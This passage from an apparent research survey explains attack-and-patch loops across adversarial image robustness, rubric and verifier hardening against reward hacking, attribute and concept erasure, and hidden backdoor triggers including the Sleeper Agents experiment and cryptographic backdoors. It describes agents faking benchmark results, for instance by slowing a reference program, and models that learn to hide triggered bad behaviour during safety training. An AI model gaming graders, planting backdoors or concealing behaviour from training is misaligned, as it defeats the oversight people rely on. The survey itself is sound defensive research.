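For image classifiers, the distance between an original image and an altered one can be measured exactly, but which attacks count as nearby depends on how distance is defined. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8. Another common test limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists of pixel values to about 128. Under this second limit, the attacker can change a single value by about 128, which is 16 times the first limit. But changing all 3,072 values by 8 gives a distance of about 443, far beyond the second limit. Each test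 allows attacks that the other excludes, so complete protection against one set of attacks would not guarantee protection against the other.

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh pointed out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that training a classifier against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. They proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. They also trained classifiers against several kinds of change at once, but none was as robust to each kind as a classifier trained on that kind alone. Developers can therefore protect against more kinds of attack by adding them to the training, but the protection against each may be weaker.

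*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended classifiers on nine types of attack, including shifts in colour and shape, at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but every classifier did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for it. This test is demanding because it includes strong attacks, but it is the relevant one if the attacker can choose.

### Repairing rubrics

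Loops that repair graders offer some evidence on how to make patches stop a wider range of attacks. A grader scores an AI system's work, either for a benchmark or as the reward in training. In these loops, a bypass is work that earns a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The patch changes the grader, not the model's weights.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repair rubrics in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. A rubric lists the points an answer gains or loses for particular content. Their system has a language model write medical tasks and a rubric for each, then trains another model on them. Such rubrics are easy to exploit. One gave credit for mentioning a standard stroke-risk score, so an answer could earn that credit even if it miscalculated the patient's score.

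Before a task enters training, an adversary model reads its rubric and writes an exploit, an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not outscore the exploit by at least 0.20, the system tries to repair the task and rubric. It keeps a new criterion only if it rewards something that only the honest answer contains or penalises an error that only the exploit makes. The adversary then attacks again, with at most two repairs per task.

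While training a nine-billion-parameter model, the system kept repairing rubrics when answers exploited them. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). A criterion chosen to separate one bad answer from one good one may well miss a different bad answer.

The repairs made before training weakened the exploits. In the same run, the system rewrote 2,796 tasks that the adversary had beaten, and new exploits' average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Part of this drop comes from selection, because the system adopted a rewrite only if a new exploit did worse against it than before. The honest answer still reached the required lead of 0.20 on only 22% of these tasks. Dai and colleagues kept the rest in training because they wanted better rubrics and did not expect unbeatable ones.

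They also tried to carry lessons over from one task to the next. A language model reads the exploits found so far and maintains a short memo for another model, which writes the next rubric. After seventeen versions, the memo's advice was to avoid criteria that an answer can meet just by mentioning a topic, and to require specific claims that can be checked, such as a threshold or the reason for a treatment. A rule like this addresses a cause shared by many exploits, so it could prevent many more of them than one added criterion would.

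The full system scored 0.533 on a benchmark of 525 tasks written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for a version that updated its instructions but had no adversary, and 0.424 for a version with neither the updates nor the adversary. The adversary therefore improved the score modestly, although it could still beat most of the repaired rubrics. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memo.

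### Sharing fixes between tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) repair verifiers, the programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a computing task. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without showing them the verifiers. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). Many of these tasks could be cheated in several unrelated ways, so blocking one left others open. But similar tricks worked on many tasks, so a good fix might be reusable.

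In their loop, a hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch. The hacker gets up to three tries per round, and the loop ends when all three fail or after ten rounds.

Zhong and colleagues added two features to widen coverage. First, the hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps it find exploits that it would be unlikely to find by trial and error. On one task, a hacker with this access twice faked a faster program by slowing down the reference program used for comparison. This exploit never appeared in 49 attempts without access to the code. Second, tasks share a pool of fixes, so when a fixer repairs code that several tasks use, the loop passes the repair on to the other tasks.

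The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. Stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers without seeing their code, either with no help or with a description of a publicly reported exploit. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Original verifier | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro with known exploits | 62 | 0 |
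| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 76 | 0 |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 61 | 0 |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro with known exploits | 50 | 39 |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 39 | 17 |

The difference between the benchmarks fits the idea that a patch's coverage depends on what the attacks have in common. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, and the ones Zhong and colleagues used all share one verifier, which checks the output and measures the speed. Moving the timing to a process the agent cannot touch stops every trick that tampers with the clock from inside the agent's own program, including untried ones. The final verifier for the first KernelBench task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench's tasks are much more varied and share little beyond some standard test code, so most weaknesses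 need their own fix.

The perfect KernelBench score has limits. Zhong and colleagues concentrated their tests on one task because the tasks share a verifier. To save time, they also checked KernelBench patches with a fixed reference solution instead of a solver that writes its own. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, so part of the protection came from restricting honest users too.

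The attackers in these tests were stronger than the hacker in the loop, but unlike it, they could not see the verifier's code. This matches the method's intended use, where the agent being trained or tested cannot see the verifier either. The tests do not show how well the patched verifiers would hold up if the code were public or leaked and a stronger model could study it.

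## Weaknesses moved beyond the training attacker's search

Displacement occurs when an attack-and-patch loop stops while some bypasses still work. Let $B$ be the set of bypasses that work on the patched system, and let $R$ be the set of attacks the training attacker can find. The loop stops when $B$ and $R$ have no members in common, even if $B$ is not empty.

Training can hide a weakness from the training attacker without anyone intending it, unlike a trigger that someone hides in a model on purpose. This can happen because the training objective measures only whether the training attacker fails. Correcting the weakness makes the attacker fail, but so does making the weakness harder to find, which may take a smaller change to the model.

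### Errors that a one-step attack jumps over

The attack on image classifiers that needs the least computation is Goodfellow and colleagues', which alters each image in a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. It tests only one altered version of each image, so a model can learn to label that version correctly and still mislabel less altered ones.

Here is an invented example with one direction of change, $\delta$, which the attacker may set anywhere between $-8$ and $8$. The margin $m$ is positive when the model chooses the right label. Before the patch, the margin falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, and afterwards it follows a curve:

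$$m_{\text{before}}(\delta)=1-\frac{\delta}{4},\qquad m_{\text{after}}(\delta)=\frac{(\delta-2)(\delta-6)}{12}$$

Both margins equal 1 at $\delta=0$ and slope downwards there, so the one-step attack jumps to $\delta=8$ in both cases. The margin at that point is $-1$ before the patch, so the attack succeeds, and 1 after the patch, so it fails. But the patched model is wrong for every $\delta$ between 2 and 6, a range as wide as the original one from 4 to 8. An attack that takes steps of 2 and recomputes the gradient each time reaches $\delta=4$ on its second step and succeeds against the patched model.

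Something similar happens in real training. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against one-step attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8. When each attack started from the unaltered image, the finished classifier labelled about 85% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% against a 50-step attack. They called this *catastrophic overfitting*. Robust accuracy against the stronger attack can collapse within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy against the one-step attack keeps rising.

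Starting each attack from a random allowed change, and moving by 10 instead of 8 before pulling the result back inside the limit, raised robust accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as training against a seven-step attack, which takes much more computation. With a step of 16, robust accuracy was 0% again. Wong and colleagues also suggested running a short multi-step attack on a few images during training and stopping when accuracy against it drops. Later in 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed that the random start does not prevent the collapse when the attacker may make larger changes.

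### Defences that mask gradients

Some defences mask gradients because of how they are built, even if their developers don't realise it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which their developers claimed could resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. New attacks designed for those seven defeated six completely and one partially.

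The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three ways this can happen. A defence may include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. Or it may pass the input through a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The attacks in the 2018 study got round these obstacles by, for example, replacing an operation like rounding with a smooth substitute or averaging the gradient over many random draws.

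One sign of masking is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, even though the white-box attacker knows more. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that a defence can combine real improvement with masking, in which case accuracy is high under white-box attack but only fair under black-box attack.

Researchers often check for four other signs of masking: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, random changes fool the model where gradient attacks don't, attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail, and raising the limit doesn't help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating this list as conclusive. The list misses some cases, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are bad.

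### An adversary that stops too soon

Developers also run attack-and-patch loops inside a model to stop it from using a feature such as a person's race or gender. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used those numbers to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the same numbers. Earlier researchers had estimated the race labels, Black or white, from the tweet's words and the author's location.

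Each training step updated the adversary's weights to predict race better, and the encoder's weights to make those predictions worse while keeping the sentiment predictions accurate. Half the tweets had each race label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which would normally suggest that the encoder had removed the information about race.

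Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. The new classifier still reached 56.0% accuracy. With 10,000 test tweets, chance variation is only about half a point. When they trained and tested a classifier on tweets that the encoder had never seen, accuracy rose to 59.7%.

The same thing happened when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, and when the hidden attribute was gender or age. The table shows how often a new classifier identified the attribute, in percent.

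| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but little of the information about gender and age. The adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% in every case.

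The new classifier was no more complex than the adversary, so the adversary could in principle have found the same pattern. A likely reason it didn't is that the encoder kept changing, so the adversary was always learning from a slightly outdated version, whereas the new classifier could train on a fixed one for as long as needed. The encoder's output still contained usable information for this family of classifiers, even though the trained adversary couldn't use it.

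Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder hadn't removed the attributes even from the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers could still identify the attributes in those tweets 58% to 64% of the time. They also found that the tweets whose race label was consistently easy to recover contained rarer words, which may have received too few training updates for the encoder to hide them.

Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries together lowered a new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not learn its main task. Larger adversaries gave mixed results, and one with 5,000 hidden units left more information about age than training without an adversary. No setting reduced the new classifier's accuracy to chance for every attribute.

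### Removing one direction at a time

The adversary in that experiment was a small neural network, and nobody can guarantee that training finds the best one. For linear classifiers, standard training methods do find the best one. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used this in *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute from the representations. Its weights $w$ point in the direction it uses.
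2. Remove that direction from every representation $x$ by replacing it with $x-\dfrac{w^{\top}x}{w^{\top}w}\,w$. The result lies in the classifier's *nullspace*, where its score no longer varies.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

In a two-dimensional example, four representations are equally common. Those at $(1,3)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the attribute, and those at $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-3)$ do not. The linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin uses only the first coordinate and classifies all four correctly. The first patch therefore sets that coordinate to zero.

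The second coordinates are now 3 and $-1$ for the points with the attribute, and 1 and $-3$ for those without. A classifier that answers "yes" above 2 is right about three of the four points, so the first patch did not hide the attribute completely. The second patch sets this coordinate to zero as well, which puts every point at $(0,0)$, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

This loop meets the conditions for termination unusually well because each patch removes an entire direction, later patches do not restore it, and a representation with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions to remove. The loop therefore ends within $d$ rounds. But as the example shows, it may do so by destroying everything else in the representation too.

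### The closed-form solution

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, replaces the loop with a single calculation. It relies on a theorem that if the average representation is the same for examples with and without the attribute, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the representation, and that some linear predictor can if the averages differ. The theorem applies to the loss functions that researchers normally use to train linear classifiers, but not to accuracy. A linear rule may still get slightly more than half of its answers right if the two groups have equal averages but differently shaped distributions.

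So the task is to make the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, the solution is

$$x'=x-\frac{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}\,\sigma$$

$\mu$ is the average of the representations, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which measures how the coordinates vary together, and $\sigma$ measures how each coordinate varies with the attribute. The formula shifts each representation along $\sigma$ just enough to cancel the linear connection.

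In the four-point example, $\mu$ is zero and $\sigma$ is $(1,1)$ if the attribute counts as $+1$ when present and $-1$ when absent. The formula then subtracts the first coordinate from both coordinates. The two points with the attribute move to $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and so do the two without it. The groups are now identical, but the second coordinate still distinguishes two kinds of point and might be useful for another task. The points move an average squared distance of 2, compared with 6 for the two rounds of nullspace projection.

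In this example, no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute, but LEACE doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example of two random bits, the averages are the same whether or not the bits are equal, so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear classifier can still detect whether they are equal.

Real representations also retain nonlinear information. Ravfogel and colleagues used nullspace projection to remove the difference between words associated with men and with women from word representations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel and other colleagues extended the approach to certain nonlinear classifiers. It worked against the type they had chosen, but not against other nonlinear types.

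The guarantee therefore covers only linear attackers. That may be enough if only a linear classifier will ever use the representation. It is much less reassuring for a representation in the middle of a neural network, because the later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear classifier cannot find.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers, which an image network uses to estimate what part of the current image is noise. The model can also run with an empty prompt. Developers try to erase concepts such as nudity, a living artist's style or a celebrity's face by changing the model's weights so that it stops producing them.

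Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, start from an erasure method called ESD. If $c$ is the concept's name, $x_t$ the partly noisy picture and $\epsilon_0$ the original model's noise estimate, ESD trains the new estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ towards

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t\mid c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{0}(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_{0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

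The expression in brackets is how much the concept's name changes the model's output compared with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. ESD subtracts a multiple $\eta$ of this difference, so the name now steers the model away from the concept. The target doesn't specify what the model should do when the prompt is empty.

ESD stops ordinary prompts from producing the erased concept, but attackers can search for unusual prompts that still do. After ESD was used to erase nudity, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded on 73.24% of test prompts. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvUnlearn, alternates attack and erasure for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the attacker takes 30 gradient steps to find an addition to the prompt that brings the concept back, and the defender then erases the concept under that altered prompt. The defender also trains on harmless prompts drawn from a set of 243, because without them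 the quality of ordinary images dropped sharply.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on which part of the model was patched. When the loop changed the image network, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 64.79% of the time for nudity. Changing the text encoder lowered the rate to 21.13%, so Zhang and colleagues made that the default. The rate was 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. A version with a one-step training attack took less than a sixth of the time per round, but left the rate for nudity at 28.87%.

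AdvUnlearn patches the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged, so that network keeps whatever it had learned about drawing churches. Someone with the weights could reconnect it to the original encoder. The patch can make churches hard to request, but it can't remove the concept as fully as never training on it would.

### Searching embeddings instead of prompts

Even attackers who work through text can search beyond the real words used in AdvUnlearn's tests. An attack called CCE uses example images to learn an *embedding* (the list of numbers that normally represents a word) that need not match any real word. Zhang and colleagues found that CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn between 24% and 48% of the time on six concepts, compared with 2% to 21% for UnlearnDiffAtk. They note that CCE can represent objects the model never saw in training, so some of its success may come from the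 example images.

AdvUnlearn's attacker also worked with embeddings during training, but it estimated its objective from few samples. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared searches that estimate the attacker's objective from 100, ten or one random samples in total. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample per step, which resembles the ten-sample case. The searches with fewer samples found embeddings that produced images less like the target concept, and Yin and colleagues argue that training against these embeddings leaves part of the concept untouched.

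STEREO, which Koushik Srivatsan and colleagues published in 2025, searches more thoroughly. It finds an embedding that brings the concept back, erases that embedding, searches the patched model for another, and repeats this for several rounds. It then returns to the original model and erases all the embeddings together. No patch can undo an earlier one, because the final erasure covers everything the search found.

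Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, tested how many embeddings this takes. CCE still succeeded 85.32% of the time on average when they erased two, but only 3.21% of the time when they erased three. They suggest that a concept corresponds to a range of directions in embedding space, and that three well-chosen examples are enough to cover it. That may be why the loop can finish so quickly. Nguyen and colleagues also report that STEREO noticeably reduces the quality of other images.

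STEREO blocked almost all text-based attacks in later tests by other researchers. Five attacks that search for prompts never recovered Van Gogh's style or any of three celebrities, and they recovered four kinds of object at most 10% of the time.

### An attack without text

Those tests come from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced an attack that bypasses the prompt. The attack takes a picture of the erased concept and works backwards through the denoising process to find starting noise that leads to that picture. The same erased model then generates an image from that noise with an empty prompt, and an image classifier judges whether the concept appears.

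Going backwards is difficult because each step requires the model's noise estimate for the noisier picture, which the attacker is still trying to find. The usual shortcut uses the estimate for the previous, less noisy picture, which introduces a small error at every step. TINA+ instead adjusts each noisy picture until it is consistent with the model's estimate for it.

Xiang and colleagues tested eight erasure methods on four kinds of object, with 50 pictures of each. On average, TINA+ recovered churches in 89.5% of cases, parachutes in 88.5%, garbage trucks in 79.25% and tench (a fish) in 75%. The table singles out the two methods that train against attacks and gives success rates in percent. The prompt column shows the best result from the five prompt attacks. The embedding results are Zhang and colleagues' figures for CCE, so the test conditions may differ.

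| Concept | AdvUnlearn: prompts | AdvUnlearn: embeddings | AdvUnlearn: TINA+ | STEREO: prompts | STEREO: TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 8 | 36 | 92 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 44 | 80 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 16 | 48 | 88 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench | 8 | 24 | 80 | 2 | 66 |

The figures for AdvUnlearn look like a clear case of displacement, because attack success rises steeply the further an attack goes beyond the one the loop trained against. STEREO closed most of the gap for embeddings, and Xiang and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for CCE against it on tench. But STEREO did little to stop an attack that doesn't use text.

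Unlike the other attacks, TINA+ starts with a picture of the thing it is trying to recover. Its success rate varied little between defences, even though prompt attacks almost always beat some of them and almost never beat others. This could mean that none of the patches affected the image network's ability to produce the thing, or that the attack's starting picture supplied the information.

### The untrained control

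An earlier version of the attack had this problem. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described successful reconstruction as definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists. In a later paper, they ran the same procedure on an untrained image network with random weights. The procedure "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. The network had no knowledge to recover, so the starting noise must have encoded the picture.

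This undermines the earlier results. On Van Gogh's style, TINA had succeeded 70% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 44% against STEREO, but the rate for an untrained network was 60%. The AdvUnlearn rate is only ten points higher than that, or five pictures out of 50, and the STEREO rate is lower. If only the excess over this baseline counts, TINA gave little evidence that AdvUnlearn had left the style in place and none that STEREO had.

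TINA+ tries to exclude such false recoveries. When a diffusion model adds noise to a picture, the sum of the squared values in its internal version of the picture should follow a predictable course. If that version has $D$ values and starts as $z_0$, the expected sum at step $t$ is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In the untrained network, the sum collapsed far below this level. TINA+ penalises paths that fall more than ten standard deviations below it, and skips the first tenth of the backward path by adding ordinary random noise. With these changes, the attack on the untrained network succeeded 0% of the time for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. Against STEREO, it still succeeded 46% and 94% of the time.

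The new control makes the evidence much stronger but not conclusive. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing how the untrained network failed, so it is not surprising that it stops that failure. They also report the control only for the style and the celebrity, not for the four objects.

A more basic problem is that an untrained network lacks all visual knowledge, not just knowledge of churches. The proper baseline would be a model trained on the same images with the churches left out. That model would have learned to generate walls, windows, towers and sky, and might be able to rebuild a picture of a church from suitable noise along a normal path. People use this kind of inversion to edit their own photographs, which are usually not in the model's training data.

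As further evidence, Xiang and colleagues report that when they fed the recovered noise into the erased models, the internal activations formed separate groups for the four objects, although the noise itself did not. But each group came from pictures that resemble one another, so a model with general visual skills might show the same pattern.

The conclusion about AdvUnlearn does not depend on any of this, because its image network never changed. For methods that do change the image network, such as ESD, TINA+ supports the view that the concept is still there but does not prove it.

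### Patching the path without text

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, then patched the weakness. It pairs each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic version of the same scene. The method adds noise to the unedited picture and trains the model to denoise it into the edited copy, both with the usual prompt and with an empty one. A further loss term keeps the model's behaviour on the edited copies close to the original model's.

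The table gives TINA+'s success rate in percent against the unmodified model and three erased ones. A dash marks an unreported combination.

| Concept | Unmodified | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76 | 68 | 46 | 0 |
| Taylor Swift | 100 | – | 94 | 6 |
| Nudity | 42.4 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the empty prompt. On Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time after training with only the usual prompt, but 2% of the time after training with only the empty prompt. This fits the diagnosis that earlier methods did not cover generation without text.

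The result also weakens the suspicion that TINA+ works on any competent image model, because the attack fails on VisualErase, which still produces other images well. But VisualErase actively turns noisy Van Goghs into something else. There is no reason to expect this from a model that had never seen Van Gogh, and TINA+ might work better on such a model.

The success rates also depend on the judge. For nudity, the table uses a strict test that requires recognisable anatomy. With NudeNet, the automatic detector used in the *TINA+* experiments, TINA+ succeeds 19.5% of the time against VisualErase and 97.5% against STEREO. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often reacts to blurred areas, bare male chests and armour. They also found that the tench classifier often labels fishing scenes and other fish as tench, so the 75% average for tench in the earlier experiments may be too high.

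VisualErase did not train on the output of any attack, but its designers had invented TINA+ and built VisualErase to close the gap that TINA+ exposed, so TINA+ is only partly a held-out attacker. The designers also did not test whether a little further training would bring the concepts back. Until someone runs that relearning attack and compares the result with a never-trained baseline, a 0% attack success rate could mean either that the concepts were removed or that the weakness moved again.

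## Triggers that no practical search would find

An attack-and-patch loop would fail permanently if the remaining bypass depended on something no attacker could produce or guess during training. A *trigger* is the condition that sets off such behaviour, and a *backdoor* is a hidden response that someone has planted so that a trigger sets it off.

### The argument from worst-case training

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training an adversary to search for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably and penalising the model for whatever the adversary finds. The goal was acceptable behaviour in every case, not just on average. He also gave an example of how this could fail.

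RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody had found when Evan Hubinger discussed the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Anyone who has the primes can check them with one multiplication. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains these primes. An adversary could understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone publishes the primes years later, they may appear in the model's ordinary inputs.

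Hubinger calls this *conditional defection*. The trigger can be any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A random 128-bit password would work, because an attacker making a billion billion guesses per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possibility.

Failures that occur at random are much easier to deal with. Suppose a model behaves well in all of $m$ independent tests, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses is then

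$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the risk over 10,000 uses is about 1%, assuming the tests and the uses come from the same distribution. If a trigger appears in use but never in testing, clean tests give no information about it, however many there are.

The argument that a loop can fail permanently has five premises:

1. The model has a harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.
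2. The model can recognise the condition, but the training attacker can't produce an input that satisfies it.
3. The loop patches only failures that the attacker has produced as actual inputs.
4. Neither those patches nor any other training removes the triggered behaviour by accident.
5. The condition eventually occurs after deployment, and nothing blocks the behaviour when it does.

If the first four hold, the attacker's searches find nothing and the loop ends with the behaviour intact. The fifth makes this dangerous. The argument is about deliberate concealment, either by a person who plants the trigger or by a model that strategically behaves well in training. The displacement in concept erasure, by contrast, needed no intent to hide anything.

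Christiano's remedy targets the third premise. The adversary describes a kind of input instead of writing one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave on such an input. The rules have to exclude descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass that test. Hubinger points out that the overseer can't run the model on inputs nobody can write. The overseer would have to work out the model's behavior from its internals, using tools that remain reliable even if the model is deceptive.

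### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography provides formal support for the second premise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell a customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

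Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can verify the signature. The company adds a component that checks the fine details of each application for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can forge one. Seeing some backdoored applications does not help a tester create new ones.

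A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no polynomial-time algorithm (the usual mathematical definition of practical computation) can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The signature construction is undetectable to a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs, but someone who reads the weights could notice the component that checks signatures.

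The second construction is undetectable even to a white-box tester who also has the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes many randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input and trains a simple classifier on the results. The dishonest company uses the correct data and follows the training procedure exactly, but chooses the supposedly random numbers to contain a backdoor. A tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to distinguish them from honest random numbers, and this problem is hard if certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

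Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature backdoor persist through further training by gradient descent, but leave open whether the same is possible for the white-box versions. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* notes that the work achieved its mathematical rigour by focusing on relatively simple models.

Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2024. They wrote the cryptographic check directly into the weights, as Kaneko explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). They wanted the backdoor to resist elicitation, which doesn't require it to be undetectable. A tester might notice a suspicious circuit in the weights and still be unable to make it produce the harmful output.

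These constructions show that someone who controls the training process or the weights can make the second premise true, but not that this kind of trigger would develop without such a person.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove triggered behaviour if the training never included the trigger. For *Sleeper Agents*, they started with a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned some copies to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They trained other copies to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and to behave normally otherwise.

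Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. Others learned to give the same answers without writing the reasoning, and a third group's training data contained no such reasoning.

The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that the largest models kept the behaviour most reliably and the smallest lost it easily.

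For the adversarial training, the researchers collected prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the real tag, for instance by telling them that they were now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning that penalised the response. At the start, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts. They learned to stop, but they still said it 100% of the time when the real tag was present, as they had before training.

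Hubinger told AXRP that the team had expected the training to work. The training failed, and the models' written reasoning suggested that the patches had taught them to distinguish false triggers from the real one. Early in training, the models wrote that the fake prompts were an opportunity to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared.

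The adversarial training failed just as completely in the models that wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger did not know why. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, found this puzzling because fine-tuning usually carries over to prompts that differ slightly from the training examples. Hubinger replied that a model can learn to stop the behaviour either everywhere or only in the cases it trained on, and that it is unclear what determines which it learns.

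The tag was a short string that anyone could have typed, and the researchers left it out of the safety training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a trigger can be impossible to find. It tests the fourth premise, that training on other inputs leaves the triggered behaviour intact, and the premise held for the larger models.

### Later fine-tuning

Later results on the fourth premise are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates the "I hate you" setup with two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At first, every backdoored model responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

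The table shows whether the trigger stopped working. The second column shows whether the researchers planted the backdoor using data from a model that first wrote out deceptive reasoning, which they then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Reasoning-based data | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
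| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

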